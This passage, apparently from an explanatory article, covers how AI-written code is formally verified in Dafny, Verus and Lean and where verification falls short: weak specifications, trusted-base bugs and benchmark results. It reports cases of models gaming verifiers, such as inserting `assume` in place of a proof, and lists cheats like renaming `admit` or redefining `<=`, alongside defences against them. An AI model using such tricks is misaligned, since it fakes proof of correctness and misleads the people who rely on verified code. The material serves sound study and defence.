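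Another remedy is to check each statement separately. This reduced the work for one algorithm from 113 million units to 5 million, but made the solver run out of memory on another. A timeout can also mean that the statement is false. In seven cases where nothing else had helped, the agent tested the statement on examples and found that it was false. Wesselink and colleagues often found organising the proof for the solver harder than the mathematics.

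Unsupported language features and libraries are another obstacle. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed decimal numbers or certain data structures, because Verus couldn't handle them. Even so, Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite parts of the code or specification in 27 problems before translating them, for example by replacing hash maps, a very common way to look things up, with lists. An ordinary application also calls many libraries that have no formal specification, so someone has to write a specification for each call or trust the library without proof.

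Concurrent programs, which do several things at once, are even harder to prove correct. The proof of `Max` assumes that nothing else changes the list while the loop runs. If another part of the program could add a number to it, the result might be out of date before the method returned. Two parts with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover them all, usually through rules about which part may change shared data and when. The contest problems and textbook algorithms in VeriContest, LCB-Pro-Dafny and AlgoVeri don't test concurrency.

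In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved 72 lemmas for the Lean version of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. These lemmas are part of the framework itself, so proving them doesn't show that an agent can write a concurrent application and prove it correct.

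## What does a proof miss when the specification is wrong?

A verifier compares code with its specification. It can't tell whether the specification describes what the user wanted. Suppose the `Max` method from the previous section had a weaker postcondition:

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, because 0 is never negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of 7.

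The original postcondition had two parts, and dropping either one also lets wrong programs pass verification. If the result only has to be in the list, the program can return the first element. If it only has to be at least as large as every element, the program can add up the absolute values and return 15. A faulty precondition can be even worse. If it requires a list whose length is both above and below zero, no input satisfies it, so any program passes and the proof is vacuous.

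Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define the strength of a specification by the outputs it allows. If $Q(x,y)$ means that the postcondition accepts output $y$ for input $x$, the allowed outputs are

$$A(x) = \{\,y : Q(x,y)\,\}$$

A specification is strong if $A(x)$ contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if $A(x)$ contains more than one for some input. A strong specification can still be wrong, such as one that describes the smallest number in the list when the user wants the largest. A weak specification can be right if the user would accept any of several answers.

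Experts also write specifications that are too weak. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. Its code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Other researchers switched off the part that discards repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, a change like that could charge a customer twice.

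### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the postcondition refers to a separate specification, and whether that specification matches the request. To show that the first two can come apart, they reproduced an existing pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes Dafny code for translation into Python:

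| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The pipeline never prompted the model to write postconditions. The example in its prompt was a method without one, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes will pass during verification and checks only when the program runs. For 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny had therefore proved little more than that the program finishes and doesn't do anything invalid, such as reading past the end of a list. The programs were mostly good, with 92.6% of all samples passing HumanEval's basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance wasn't evidence of their quality.

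The 1.9% figure is easy to misread because the check only tests whether at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function that the specification file defines. The correct version of `Max` would fail because it states its postcondition directly, while a postcondition that calls a predicate defined as always true would pass. Failing the check therefore doesn't prove that a specification is empty, and the share of programs with no postcondition is the stronger finding.

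Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the check. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on MBPP-Rust, a set of basic problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed them on the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Weak specifications are only one possible cause. The tests or the translation from Dafny to Rust may be faulty, and some programs may have been too slow, as were the verified programs of Breen and colleagues that failed contest tests.

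A specification can be faulty even when the program gives the right answers. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which compare the precondition with a reference and test the postcondition.

### Running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs

Xie and colleagues built the postcondition test, Post2Exe, for VeriContest. It turns a postcondition into a program that takes an input and a proposed output and reports whether the postcondition accepts the pair. A good postcondition accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, the candidates for `Max` give these results:

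| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m` is not negative | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `m` is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| No element exceeds `m` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The last two together | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The test detects an incomplete postcondition only if its wrong outputs include one that the postcondition accepts. If 8 weren't among them, the third postcondition would look complete. To produce wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues had a model write five plausible but faulty versions of each program, generated more faulty versions automatically, and altered correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 pairs of an input and a wrong output.

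These tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in a benchmark whose specifications people had already reviewed. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing, but its postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

Post2Exe converted 85% of the postconditions in VeriContest. Those it couldn't convert include statements about all whole numbers, which no program can check one by one. *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2024) proposes testing such specifications symbolically, by having a verifier reason about an example instead of running it.

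Serbanuta and colleagues faced a similar limit when they restated VeriContest's specifications for Lean. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. Agents reviewed the rest, except in two groups totaling 178 specifications, where they read only a sample of 40 and the other 138 were neither tested nor reviewed. The agents found no errors in the specifications they read.

The outputs treated as correct can also be wrong. In VeriContest they come from programs that had passed the contest site's own tests, but an agent working on a new task may have only its own program to generate them. A postcondition that shares that program's bugs will then pass the test.

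### Comparing the code, the description and the specification

A description in plain language gives a specification something else to agree with. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, check a Dafny program, its specification and its description against each other, using GPT-4 to rewrite one into another:

| Starting point | What Clover does | How it compares the result with the original |
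|---|---|---|
| Code and specification | Runs the verifier | Dafny must accept the code |
| Specification | Writes new code | Same outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Writes new code | Same outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Writes a new specification | Dafny must prove the two equivalent |
| Specification | Writes a new description | GPT-4 judges whether they match |
| Code | Writes a new description | GPT-4 judges whether they match |

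Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks. The version of `Max` that returns 0 would pass the first check but should fail another. Given the description "returns the largest number in the list", GPT-4 should write both parts of the correct postcondition, and Dafny couldn't prove them equivalent to `m >= 0`.

With up to ten tries at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and none of 240 faulty variants. The check that generates a new specification from the description caught all 60 variants with a weakened specification. When the description was also weakened to match, this check caught only 30 of 60, and other checks caught the rest.

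GPT-4 often overlooked missing details when judging descriptions. Five inputs is also a small number, and Clover couldn't handle helper functions, which ruled out 15 of the 50 programs in an outside collection. Newer models would probably remove some of these limits. A misreading shared by the code, specification and description is harder to fix, and Sun and colleagues didn't test variants in which all three had changed.

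### Changing the code to test the specification

Mutation testing, which measures how well tests detect faults, can also be used on specifications. A tool changes the code but not the specification, then reruns the verifier. If the changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied this method to 794 Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the changed programs that still passed found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

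The manual check is necessary because some mutations don't change the program's output. For example, replacing `a[i] > m` with `a[i] >= m` in `Max` gives the same result for every list. DafnyCert automates this step by searching for an input on which the original and the mutant return different outputs. In one benchmark, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The benchmark labelled the method's specification as strong, but the postcondition required only that the result not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 therefore passed verification, although the original returned 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

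To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the method twice with the same input. Dafny must then prove from the specification alone that the two results are equal. The proof fails if the specification allows two different outputs for that input.

Silva and colleagues produced evidence of one kind or the other for all 3,910 methods in two benchmarks, though the tool needed help with 340. They found 3,323 weak specifications (85%). The benchmarks had already labelled many of these as weak, but 16.3% of all the labels were wrong. Of the 218 labels that people had assigned by hand, 20 were wrong, and in 19 of those cases the specification was weaker than labelled.

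One can also change the specification and keep the code. If a program that satisfies "the result is in the list" also satisfies the stricter "the result is in the list and no element exceeds it", the first specification may have left out a requirement. But the added condition may only describe an incidental behavior of this program, such as the order in which it returns several results. Neither changing the code nor changing the specification can reveal that a strong specification describes the wrong thing, such as the smallest number instead of the largest.

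### What a reviewer has to read

Someone who knows what the user meant has to make that last judgement, which requires a lot of reading for realistic software. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, which is based on real bug reports.

Reviewers also miss specification bugs. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes such bugs in C code that had already passed verification, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. One specification was supposed to require that a buffer without any memory have a capacity of zero. It checked the buffer's current length instead, so it would allow an empty buffer with a stated capacity of 100 bytes but no memory. A tool that looked for unreachable checks exposed other bugs. In a simplified example, the check ran only if a number was both less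 than `b - 5` and at least `b + 5`.

A model can do some of the reviewing. In the benchmark by Breen and colleagues, a model flagged 14 of 250 specifications whose meaning needed correcting. But a model that makes the same misreading as the specification's writer may miss the error.

Concrete cases are probably easier to review than formulas. The owner of the coupon shop may not notice that a specification has `<` where it needs `<=`, but can answer the question "Should the coupon work on 31 March?" The tools above can supply such cases. For example, DafnyCert finds inputs for which a specification allows two different results.

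### Assuming what the proof should show

Even a correct specification gives no protection if the proof takes its conclusion for granted. Verus has several commands that make it accept a statement without proof, as *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains:

| Command | What Verus accepts without proof |
|---|---|
| `assume` | The stated fact |
| `admit` | Whatever remains to prove at that point |
| `external_body` | A function's postcondition, without checking the function's code |
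| `axiom` | A lemma |

These commands are meant for stating facts about hardware or outside libraries that Verus can't examine. If they are used in place of a proof, Verus still reports zero errors. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) reprints a case in which a model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a limit. The model instead assumed, at the end of the function, that every number was below the limit.

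Xie and colleagues run Verus with an option that forbids commands such as `assume` and `admit`. Another defence is to list the assumptions in the original file and reject any that the model adds. This check has to cover the whole file, because a model can put `assume` inside a macro or import `admit` under another name.

Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. Ye and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms, and 368 results in their benchmark failed this check. Some of the rejected statements were true, but the agent had confirmed them by checking a finite set of cases outside the kernel. The check also misses cheats that add no axiom, such as redefining `<=` so that every comparison is true. Ye and colleagues therefore also search for suspicious definitions and have a model judge them.

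### Bugs in the parts that nobody proved

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the verifier, the compiler, the runtime and the external libraries all work correctly. These parts make up the trusted computing base.

Until July 2026, Lean's kernel had a bug that let a specially built file prove any statement, including false ones, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving a report with a minimal example, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker called nanoda had a different bug instead, and a single proof could exploit both.

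Code outside the kernel can also cause errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean appearing to approve a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in a function that cuts up text.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) calls it unlikely that anyone would accidentally trigger a proof-checker bug and so believe a false theorem. That seems right for people trying to understand a proof, but an agent that tries many proofs and keeps whatever the verifier accepts is more likely to find such a bug.

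One example of a bug in a layer beneath the proved code comes from lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under one gigabyte. A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the library compresses anything. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes Claude testing the library with about 105 million fuzzing runs. Claude didn't know that the code was verified, because the experimenter had removed the theorems.

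The runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes of memory. A 64-bit computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ the sum is

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23 \;\rightarrow\; 23$$

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean up to that point. Another small ZIP file, with a stated size of several exabytes, could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which the agents had never verified.

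The CompCert study found the same pattern. None of the known bugs were in the verified parts of the compiler, and most were in the last step, which prints the instructions for the processor.

Verified cryptographic libraries can depend on many trusted parts. Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL\*, a library used in Firefox and Linux, depends on a verification tool, two stages of compilers and various system libraries. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code, for example on types of computer that the developers hadn't tested.

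Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) disputes how well the company had explained what its proofs covered, and lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. In one, a wrong specification of multiplication undermined proofs that relied on assumptions about processor instructions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a verifier reports no bug in code that meets a wrong specification.
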